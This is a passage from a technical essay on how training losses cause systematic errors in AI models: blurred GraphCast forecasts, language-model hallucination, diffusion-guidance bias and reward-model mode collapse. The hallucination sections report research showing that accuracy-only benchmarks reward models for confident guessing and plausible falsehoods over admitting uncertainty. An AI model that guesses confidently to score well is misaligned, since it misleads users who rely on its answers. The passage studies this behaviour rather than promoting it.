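The squared error above equals $(\sigma-1)^2+2\sigma(1-\rho)$. The first term measures error in variability and the second measures imperfect correlation, but a model can also reduce the second term by shrinking $\sigma$. Subich and colleagues therefore replaced the factor $\sigma$ in that term with the larger of $\sigma^2$ and 1, so that shrinking the forecast no longer lowers the loss. They applied the new loss separately at each spatial scale.

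After 26 GPU-days of further training with this loss, GraphCast's effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The original model had made tropical cyclones too weak, and the error grew with lead time. The retrained model matched their strength in the weather data used as ground truth, and located them as well as the original model did. This is good evidence that the original loss caused the smoothing, because the network's design stayed the same and the retraining data came from a set that the original model had also used. However, the new loss produced forecasts with more small-scale variation than the real weather at long lead times.

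A smooth forecast can be right on average and still too low for hot extremes. Suppose that on each of many days the temperature follows a normal distribution with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C. A perfect forecast of the mean is 41 °C every day, and its errors average to zero. But the days that turn out hotter than 42 °C average about 42.5 °C, so on those days the forecast is too low by about 1.5 °C on average.

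Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast and two similar models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken and by how much, and concluded that AI weather models are structurally limited in forecasting unprecedented conditions. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object that these models forecast a mean, and that even an ideal forecast of the mean would increasingly underestimate outcomes that researchers select for being extreme.

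Newer AI systems produce a set of possible forecasts, called an ensemble. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of these systems with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of record-breaking temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For the AI systems, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI systems still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

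Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that four AI ensembles forecast heat and cold records better than the physics-based ensemble at nearly every lead time. For wind records, the advantage faded at longer lead times and for more extreme records. Because the systems differ in more than their training losses, these comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of the loss than the GraphCast experiment. They are still evidence against the idea that a model trained on past weather can't forecast a record.

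### Underestimated rare sentences

Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so they don't have to average the alternatives into one output. But maximum likelihood penalises putting probability on nonsense only indirectly, because that leaves less probability for the text in the training data.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured how accurately language models distribute probability across sequences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they made an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2, a small model by present standards, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, which let them compute the exact probability of every sequence. They then trained new models on a million sequences from this language and compared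 the models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 others.

The new models underestimated the probability of most of these sequences, and the error was larger for rarer sequences. Some underestimation is guaranteed, because the average of $\log p_\phi-\log p_{data}$ over sequences from the language equals minus the KL divergence and is therefore below zero for any imperfect model. The sequences that gained probability are more informative. The researchers altered each test sequence up to 30 times by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The models gave these garbled sequences too much probability, much as the single bell curve gives too much to the gap between the peaks.

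But misspecification in the strict sense can't explain this result, at least for the new models that had the same design as the one that defined the language, because in principle they could have matched it exactly. When the researchers supplied 30 million fresh sequences instead of 1 million, the underestimation shrank and then levelled off. The likely causes are therefore the finite data and the way training finds the models' parameters.

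### The hallucination argument

*Hallucinations* are plausible falsehoods that a language model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that maximum likelihood training causes hallucinations even when every training text is true. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The model's tendency to give a false date is a systematic error, even though the particular date varies at random.

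Kalai and colleagues start from the observation that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid texts. Their classification test, Is-It-Valid, draws half its items from the data distribution and half uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this test by labelling a text valid when its probability under the model is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors.

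If $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error and $\text{err}_{IIV}$ is its failure rate on the test, then

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{IIV}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the data distribution assign to the texts above the threshold.

The proof covers the two ways to fail the test. First, the model may label an error as valid. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates a mislabeled one with a probability above $1/|E|$. So the model generates these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

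Second, the model may label a valid text as an error because it gives the text a probability at or below the threshold. Valid texts make up half of the test, so the data distribution gives the mislabelled ones a total probability of twice their share of the test. The total probability the model gives to all texts at or below the threshold differs from this by at most $\delta$. Valid texts there get at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, since each gets at most $1/|E|$, and errors get the rest. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

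The bound is weak when $\delta$ is large. A model that only repeats its training texts makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large if much of the data distribution lies outside the training set. The same is true of a model that always answers "I don't know", if the data contain many other answers. Maximum likelihood training penalizes both models. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the rate at which the loss changes when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If $\delta$ were not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so training should leave $\delta$ small. Models tuned further with rewards need not have a small $\delta$, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

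### Facts that appear once

The bound is larger when the Is-It-Valid test is harder. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using the *singleton rate*, the fraction of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training set. They adapt the idea from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next draw will be something new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of new birthday statements should concern people the model has never encountered. The singleton rate only indicates how many birthdays are missing from the data, and the model may well remember the ones it saw once.

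For facts with no pattern at all, they prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the lower bound is about 19% if $\delta$ is zero. With a million examples it is only about 8%, because the third term is then much larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

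This extends Kalai and Vempala's result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which didn't cover prompts or answers such as "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier framework defines a fact as whatever the document distribution contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this by letting $E$ be the set of actual falsehoods, but it still assumes that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further.

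Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, on authors' web pages and in other works' references, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet language models have often made up references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*. They point out that the singleton rate gives only a lower bound on errors, so frequent errors despite a low rate don't contradict the theory. They also suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store a list of titles. That may be right, but then the singleton rate doesn't predict one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

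The bound allows for poor models. Trigram models, an early kind of language model, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of" in both cases, so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability each time. If the two prompts are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible answers, the model is wrong at least half the time. This is misspecification in the strict sense, and no amount of training text would correct it.

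*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers an algorithm that sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings belonging to it. The paper proves that achievable hallucination rates form a strict hierarchy. For some collections of possible languages, an adversary can choose the language and the examples so that the algorithm never produces a correct string. These are worst-case results, and human writers don't choose their sentences to defeat a learning algorithm. For ordinary text, Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

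### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers tune base models partly to reduce hallucinations, so the pretraining argument can't explain why chatbots still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

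Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $c$ then expects

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

The revised version measures how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2.

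Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including no penalty, for which they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the method, when an error cost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below the zero they would have got by never answering, even though the question stated the penalty.

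The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in these models came from developers pursuing such scores. Training experiments provide more direct evidence on that question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tuned models with a binary reward based on retrieved documents. This reduced hallucinations more than any other method in the comparison, and the models learned to abstain when uncertain. Changing the reward can therefore affect how often a model guesses, which makes the incentive account plausible.

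Stating the penalty for mistakes also has a drawback, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may still misjudge when to abstain on an ordinary question.

### What larger models change

Scale removes some of these errors because a larger network can represent more distributions. Two bell curves fit the two-peak data exactly, and a model that reads the whole sentence gets "her mind" right. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten out of ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek-V3, which reads the word as a few multi-letter tokens, was poorly suited to the task.

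Blur from squared error doesn't go away in the same way, because even an unlimited network with unlimited data would output exactly the conditional mean. Forecasts do sharpen as they become more accurate, since the variability $\sigma$ that minimizes squared error rises with the correlation $\rho$. Subich and colleagues saw a GraphCast model partly sharpen in this way during training. But the atmosphere is chaotic, which limits how far $\rho$ can rise.

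Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) came closest to repeating LeBrun and colleagues' test on language models at larger scale, though they measured a related error. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, they compared how unpredictable a model's own text is with how unpredictable the model finds human text. The two should be equal. In base models with up to 72 billion parameters, the model's own text became less predictable as the text grew longer, while human text did not. A plausible reason is that the model occasionally draws a very rare token, which disrupts everything it generates afterward.

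This excess barely shrank with size for ordinary text. In the newer model families, a tenfold larger model had about 26% less of it on stories and Wikipedia articles, and about 55% less on computer code. In two older families, size made almost no difference on text. Cao and colleagues explain the gap between text and code by how common rare items are. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of drawing a token seen exactly once falls with the amount of data $m$ as

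$$m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

The measured $\alpha$ is about 1 for text, which gives an exponent of about zero, and 1.5 for code, which gives an exponent of −1/3. The match between this formula and the measured scaling is only suggestive because it rests on three datasets.

The chance of drawing a token seen once is the singleton rate, applied to tokens instead of facts. If facts followed the same law with $\alpha=1.1$, ten times as much data would cut the singleton rate by only 19%, because most of the new text would add new facts that appear only once. Training a larger network on the same data would not change the rate. A system that looks facts up can avoid this limit because it doesn't have to remember them.

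Results are more encouraging for rare items that follow patterns. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested small language models on rare words and found that those trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, even on words that occurred equally often in both training sets. The larger corpus gives a model more general knowledge of how words behave, which helps with rare words but not with facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, found that coding hallucinations were least common in Python across all the models it tested, possibly because less widely used languages require more niche knowledge.

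Further tuning can reverse an error that persists as models get larger. Cao and colleagues found that tuning models to follow instructions makes their text more predictable but worsens their fit to human text. The largest tuned models overshoot, producing text that is too predictable.

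## Errors from diffusion training and guidance

Diffusion models also train with squared error, but they avoid producing blurred averages because, unlike GraphCast, they don't output a single prediction as the final result. They use each prediction only to remove a little noise from an image, then predict again from the result.

### How a diffusion model generates an image

To make a training example, builders take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with noise $\varepsilon$, in which every value is an independent draw from the bell curve N(0, 1):

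$$x=a\,x_0+b\,\varepsilon,\qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

The signal level $a$ ranges from about 1, where the image is almost clean, to about 0, where hardly anything of it is left. A network receives the noisy image $x$ and its noise level, and learns to predict the clean image. (Many networks predict the noise instead, which comes to much the same thing, because $x$ and either one determine the other.)

The best prediction is again the conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x]$, which also gives the *score*, the gradient of the log density:

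$$\nabla\log p_a(x)=\frac{a\,\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x]-x}{b^2}$$

Here $p_a$ is the distribution of noisy images at signal level $a$. The score points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Real networks only approximate the score, and developers stop training before the network memorises its training images.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the clean image and the noise, and the sampler mixes the two estimates with slightly more image and slightly less noise than before. After a few dozen steps, no noise remains.

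The mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) from the previous section shows why this doesn't end in an average. With very small steps and a perfect network, the sampler moves $x$ according to

$$\frac{dx}{da}=3\tanh(3ax),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The right-hand side is the average of the two peaks' centres, weighted by how likely each peak is given $x$. At first $a$ is 0, the weighted average is 0 and nothing moves. Once there is some signal, a positive $x$ makes the upper peak slightly more likely, so the sampler moves $x$ up, which makes the upper peak more likely still. A starting value of 1 ends at 3.48 and a starting value of −1 ends at −3.48. Every prediction is an average, but the outputs follow the two-peaked distribution exactly.

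### Score matching and the size of groups

Up to scaling and a constant, the denoising loss at each noise level measures the gap between two scores, the model's and the data's. Statisticians call this gap the *Fisher divergence*. For a data distribution $p$ and a model $q$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\|\nabla\log p(x)-\nabla\log q(x)\|^2\right].$$

Score matching can miss errors in group proportions when the data form separate groups. Suppose 20% of a collection of photographs show cats, 80% show dogs, and no photograph lies in between. Among the cats, the overall density is 0.2 times the density of cat photographs alone. The score is the gradient of the log density, and because the logarithm turns the 0.2 into an added constant, the gradient removes it. A model with 80% cats and 20% dogs could therefore have the same score as the true distribution at every photograph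 in the collection.

Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, illustrate this with two distributions, each a mixture of the same two bell curves, which have variance 1 and are centred at −5 and 5. One distribution puts 20% of its probability in the left-hand curve, and the other puts 80% there. Their scores differ only near 0, where there are almost no data. The KL divergence between them is 0.83, but the Fisher divergence is about 0.00001. A model with the right weights but both curves shifted by less than 0.005 would have about the same Fisher divergence. As the curves move further apart, the Fisher divergence goes to zero whatever the two sets of weights are. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can be exactly zero for two different distributions made up of groups that don't overlap.

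However, diffusion models also train at high noise levels, where the groups overlap. At a signal level of 0.2, the two curves are centred at −1 and 1, with their variance unchanged. Most of the data lie where the scores differ, and the Fisher divergence is about 0.27, some 26,000 times larger. Sampling also determines which group an output will belong to at high noise. With the correct scores, starting values below −0.84, which make up 20% of draws from N(0, 1), end in the left-hand group. The blindness at low noise therefore does little harm to the samples, provided the network is accurate at high noise.

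It does matter to anyone who wants the density itself. A chemist may want to know how much more probable one shape of a molecule is than another, and some methods for combining two generative models need both densities. For these uses, researchers train a network to output an *energy*, which is minus the log density up to a constant, and compute the score from its gradient.

OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, trained such networks on a mixture of 40 bell curves in up to 128 dimensions. They checked the energies with a test that uses the model's densities at several noise levels to classify which level a noisy point came from. A model that gives a group too little weight at low noise tends to assign that group's points to higher noise levels. In 128 dimensions, networks trained only by score matching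 had an average loss of 384 on this test. Adding the test to the training objective reduced the loss to 4.4.

Yet the samples were similar in quality. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real samples, the networks with the added objective did slightly better in 8 dimensions and somewhat worse in 128. So score matching at all noise levels can produce good samples but badly wrong densities. OuYang and colleagues prove that the true densities are the only minimum of their combined objective. They also tested it on small molecular systems, but not on images.

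Training may not reach the minimum of the Fisher divergence, even when that minimum is in the right place. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Score Matching in Gaussian Mixtures* (Tyurin, 2026) gives an example in which gradient descent fits a mixture of two bell curves to data from a single one and settles on a wrong distribution. Earlier proofs cited in the paper show that the outcome depends on the noise level and the starting values, and that one curve may reach the data while the others drift away permanently. The Fisher divergence averages over the data, so a curve far from any data adds very little to it.

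Averaging instead over the model's outputs penalises the stray curve directly. Tyurin proves that gradient descent then succeeds from any starting point when the target is a single bell curve, and extends the result to several well-separated curves with random starting values. Both proofs fix the weights in advance, so they don't address blindness to weights. The reversed measure would also be hard to apply to images, because it needs the data's score at points the model generates, and builders have only examples of the data.

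### Medium brightness in Stable Diffusion

A mismatch between training and sampling caused a much more visible error. Up to version 2.1, the open image generator Stable Diffusion produced images of medium brightness, even for prompts such as "Solid black color". Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, traced the fault to the noisiest of the 1,000 noise levels in its training. At that level the network's input was

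$$x=0.068265\,x_0+0.997667\,\varepsilon.$$

The sampler, however, starts from pure noise, with a coefficient of 0 on the image.

With a coefficient of 0.068, the leftover image is negligible in any single pixel but detectable in an average over many. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image with four channels of 64 by 64 values. Averaging the 4,096 values in a channel reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 64, to about 0.016. If the channel's true average is 1, the leftover image raises the noisy channel's average by 0.068, more than four times that standard deviation. The network can therefore estimate the image's overall brightness fairly well from an input that looks like static, and it learned to rely on this information.

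In pure noise, the average of each channel is close to zero. During training, inputs with averages near zero had usually come from images of medium brightness, so the network predicted medium brightness and the later steps preserved it. Some samplers made the mismatch between training and sampling worse by skipping the noisiest level. With ten steps, for example, one common implementation started at level 901 out of 1,000. Training inputs at that level contained more of the image than those at level 1,000, but the sampler still supplied pure noise.

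More training data would not have helped, because the network's predictions suited the inputs it had been trained on. The error was systematic across samples for a given prompt, but its direction depended on the prompt, with dark scenes coming out too bright and bright scenes too dark. Someone who compared only the average brightness of all outputs with that of all training images might have found nothing wrong.

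Lin and colleagues rescaled the noise levels so that the last one was pure noise, and started sampling from that level. They also changed what the network predicts, since predicting the noise is trivial when the input contains nothing else. Finally, they reduced the overexposure caused by guidance, which worsened once training included pure noise. After further training with these changes, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could produce solid black images and white backgrounds.

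The comparison included a copy of the model that had the same further training without the changes. The copy had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 22.96, and the corrected model had 21.66. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The difference is small for a fault that made some prompts impossible to follow, because an average over ordinary captions gives little weight to prompts that call for very dark or very bright images.

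By the end of 2023 there were several remedies. *One More Step* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that some models had already adopted schedules ending in pure noise. Others used offset noise, which shifts the noise in a whole channel by a random amount during training, so that the channel's average no longer indicates the image's brightness. According to Lin and colleagues, offset noise allows dark and bright images but can make them darker or brighter than the data. Hu and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a small extra network that turns pure noise into the slightly contaminated noise the model was trained on. They did this because many people had built their own models on Stable Diffusion, and retraining the original would have made those models incompatible.

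### Why guidance misses its target

Guidance is a more deliberate departure from the trained model. A network for guided sampling makes two predictions at every step, one that takes account of the prompt or class label $c$ and one that ignores it. *Classifier-free guidance*, the usual method, combines the two scores:

$$\gamma\,\nabla\log p_a(x\mid c)+(1-\gamma)\,\nabla\log p_a(x)$$

A strength $\gamma$ of 1 gives the ordinary conditional score, and larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Lin and colleagues used 7.5.

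For a clean image, the formula is exactly the score of the tilted distribution

$$q(x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^{\gamma}.$$

This reweights the model's images by how strongly they match the prompt. Sampling from $q$ requires the score of a noisy version of $q$ at every noise level. Guidance instead adds noise to the two original distributions and then tilts the results. The order matters because adding noise averages densities over neighbouring points, while tilting raises them to a power. For example, squaring 1 and 3 and then averaging gives 5, while averaging them first and then squaring gives 4.

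*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the difference is easy to see. The data consist of two classes that occupy separate intervals. For the right-hand class, $p(c\mid x)$ is 1 throughout the right-hand interval, so raising it to a power changes nothing there, and guidance towards that class should have no effect. Instead, strong guidance concentrates the samples at the end of the interval furthest from the other class. This happens because the two classes overlap at high noise levels, so points further to the right are more likely to belong to the right-hand class, and guidance exaggerates the resulting push to the right.

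This happens even if the network has learned both scores perfectly, and errors in the scores can make it worse. With strong guidance, the sampler first overshoots the interval and then returns. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a small score error outside the interval, where training examples are scarce, can prevent the return. For any nonzero level of score error, they construct a case in which strong enough guidance almost always produces samples outside the data.

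### A case with an exact answer

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, found a family of examples in which they could calculate the guided distribution exactly. In one of them, the conditional distribution is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and the unconditional distribution is N(0, 1). They chose a single bell curve for the unconditional distribution because unconditional image models tend to be much cruder than conditional ones.

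With $\gamma=3$, the tilted density is proportional to

$$e^{-x^2/2}\cosh^3(3x)=\tfrac14\,e^{-x^2/2}\left[\cosh(9x)+3\cosh(3x)\right],$$

where $\cosh u$ is the average of $e^u$ and $e^{-u}$. The first term in the brackets gives peaks at −9 and 9 with variance 1. The second gives peaks at −3 and 3, but with less than a trillionth of the total probability.

At signal level $a$, the scores of the noisy target and of the guided sampler are then, almost exactly,

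$$-x+9a\tanh(9ax)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -x+9a\tanh(3ax).$$

The two scores differ only in that one has a 9 where the other has a 3. At $a=0.1$ and $x=1$, the outward push should be 0.64, but guidance gives 0.26. When $x$ is far from the centre and little noise remains, both tanh terms are close to 1, so the two scores are nearly equal.

The guided sampler in fact moves each point exactly as an ordinary sampler would in a different problem, in which the peaks at −9 and 9 have variance 3 and sampling starts from noise with variance 3. The real sampler starts from noise with variance 1, so its starting points lie too close to zero and its outputs too close to the centre. Pfrommer and colleagues show that the guided density is the wide mixture multiplied by

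$$W(x)=\sqrt3\,\exp\left(-\left[\Phi^{-1}(F(x))\right]^2\right).$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of the wide mixture below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the value below which that share of the bell curve N(0, 1) lies. The factor $W$ raises the density at 7 by about 69% and cuts the density at 11 by about 84%. The upper peak is therefore skewed, centred below 9, and narrower than the wide mixture's.

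| Distribution | Mean of upper group | Variance of upper group |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 3 | 1 |
| Tilted target | 9 | 1 |
| Guided samples | about 8.0 | about 1.8 |

Most of the error comes from the target. The tilted distribution has its upper group at 9, while the conditional distribution has it at 3. The sampler's error moves the group back toward 3 by about 1 and widens it. More than half of the guided samples lie further than 8 from zero, compared with about 3 in 10 million samples from the conditional distribution. Both errors would remain with perfect scores and any number of samples.

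The size of the shift depends heavily on what is assumed about the unconditional model. If that model were N(0, 10), the best single bell curve for these data, the target's peaks would be at about −3.2 and 3.2, each with a variance of 0.36. Guidance would then mainly narrow the groups. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that a real unconditional distribution should be wider than a single conditional group, but their exact solution does not allow this.

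Their approach also covers groups of unequal size. If the lower group has 20% of the probability, it keeps about 7% of the guided samples at $\gamma=3$. The tilted target would leave it only 1.5%, because tilting cubes the weights. The sampler's error therefore preserves some variety here that a more accurate sampler would lose. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite effect, in which the guided samples collapse onto one peak although the tilted target has substantial probability elsewhere.

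Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, explain how guidance reduces variety at different stages of sampling. At high noise, the score reflects little more than the average of the whole conditional distribution, and guidance exaggerates the pull towards it. Larger groups dominate that average, so fewer samples reach points that lead to smaller groups. In the middle of sampling, guidance speeds up movement towards each group without changing which starting points lead there. Near the end, it draws samples towards the centre of their group, which makes their details more alike.

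### Tests on image models

These calculations assume simple distributions and perfect scores, so Pfrommer and colleagues looked for the same effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and networks they trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They sorted the generated images into clusters and found that stronger guidance pushed each cluster away from the average unconditional image and skewed its distribution inward, as in the exact solution. They found no such shift along random directions.

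In their most informative test, the researchers predicted which images guidance would make more common. In the theory, guidance concentrates samples around the image the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero. The researchers chose prompts for which FLUX-Klein-9B produced two versions about equally often without guidance, such as an animal facing left or right. They then generated an approximate zero-noise image and counted how often each version appeared across 512 starting noises. As $\gamma$ rose, the version in the zero-noise image became more common, though the other still appeared.

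An input of exactly zero often produces badly distorted images, so the approximation instead removes the coarse patterns from an ordinary noise image and keeps the fine ones. Two caveats are that a vision-language model did the counting and that prompts with an even split are a special case. Still, it would be hard to explain by chance why the theory predicted the right version.

Jin and colleagues varied the guidance strength during sampling. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance throughout gave mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours. Weak guidance in the early steps made the layouts and colours more varied. In another test, they started several images from the same noise, disturbed them slightly halfway through and finished with either strong or weak guidance. With strong guidance, details such as the shapes of flying cars were nearly identical across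 the images.

### Correcting the sampler

Moufad and colleagues derive the exact term missing from the guided score. It pushes a sample towards points where the conditional and unconditional models' predictions of the clean image differ more. In the example with peaks at −9 and 9, the term is $9a\tanh(9ax) - 9a\tanh(3ax)$, which points outward. They prove that it shrinks to zero as the noise does, so guidance is nearly correct at low noise.

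Their remedy uses guidance mostly at low noise. It first generates an image with little or no guidance, which preserves the variety of the conditional model. It then adds a moderate amount of noise, removes it with strong guidance, and repeats this once or twice. The procedure resembles Gibbs sampling, a classical technique that samples from a difficult distribution through repeated partial updates. Adding less noise each time makes the result more accurate but requires more repetitions.

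On ImageNet, with the same number of sampling steps, the method improved a small model's FID from 2.30 to 1.78 and a large model's from 1.81 to 1.48. It also raised recall, which measures how much of the variety in the real images the model covers, from 0.57 to 0.59 for the small model and from 0.65 to 0.68 for the large one. But a simpler method, which applies guidance only at a middle range of noise levels, did about as well, with FIDs of 1.71 and 1.50 and recall of 0.61 and 0.68. Both methods avoid strong guidance at high noise, so their similar results suggest that much of the damage happens there.

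Jin and colleagues raised the guidance strength gradually towards the middle of sampling and then lowered it again. This helped most at high guidance strengths and with few sampling steps. With an average strength of 9 and ten network evaluations per image, FID improved from 39.0 with constant guidance to 30.3. With 20 evaluations it improved only from 29.1 to 28.5, so most of the gap at ten came from steps that were too large. Even with more steps, images with constant guidance were still clearly more saturated, as one would expect if guidance pushes samples outward.

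### Why users still choose guidance

Without guidance, images from diffusion models often look poor and follow the prompt loosely. Moufad and colleagues found that both image and audio models need moderate guidance, and Jin and colleagues write that nearly all large diffusion systems use it. Someone who asks for one picture of a bathroom wants a clean, convincing one, and may never notice that guidance would have put the same window in a hundred others.

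Guidance can also bring a model closer to its data. Pfrommer and colleagues summarise earlier work in which FID was best at small amounts of guidance, while a metric that responds more to the quality of individual images kept improving as guidance grew stronger. If the unguided model matched the data distribution perfectly, any guidance should make FID worse. Apparently, a little guidance corrects some of the network's errors, but the bias it adds outweighs this correction as guidance gets stronger.

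Users who raise the guidance strength give up variety and fidelity to the data distribution to get images closer to the distribution they intend. Whether the loss of variety counts as an error depends on the use. It matters little for a single illustration, but a great deal if the images are used to represent a population or train another model. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that better unconditional models may reduce the benefit of guidance. Developers often train a second, faster network to imitate a guided sampler, and that network inherits the skew.

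## Errors from reward models and automatic metrics

Tuning with a reward and a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ also tilts a model's distribution. If a reward model adds a constant bonus $b$ to every answer of a certain kind, the tuned model's odds of giving such an answer go up by a factor of

$$e^{b/\lambda}.$$

Small biases in the reward can greatly change a model's output because $\lambda$ is small. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives its usual range as 0.01 to 0.1, and uses the example of people who have no strong preference between two synonyms. Suppose raters choose the first word 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With $\lambda=0.05$, a base model that used both words equally often would use the first one 98% of the time after training.

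### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters generally prefer familiar, predictable text. They call this preference *typicality bias* and use it to explain *mode collapse*, the tendency of tuned chatbots to give much the same answer every time. In their example, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time.

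They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under the base model. If $u(y)$ is the answer's actual quality, the reward is

$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{base}(y),$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and has no effect on the result. Putting this reward into the formula for the tilted distribution gives

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{base}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(y)}{\lambda}\right).$$

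With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the power is 6. If two answers are equally good and the base model is twice as likely to produce the first, the tuned model is 64 times as likely to produce it, although raters with this bias would prefer it only 59% of the time. Suppose the base model produces five equally good jokes with probabilities of 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%. The tuned model would produce the first one 83% of the time.

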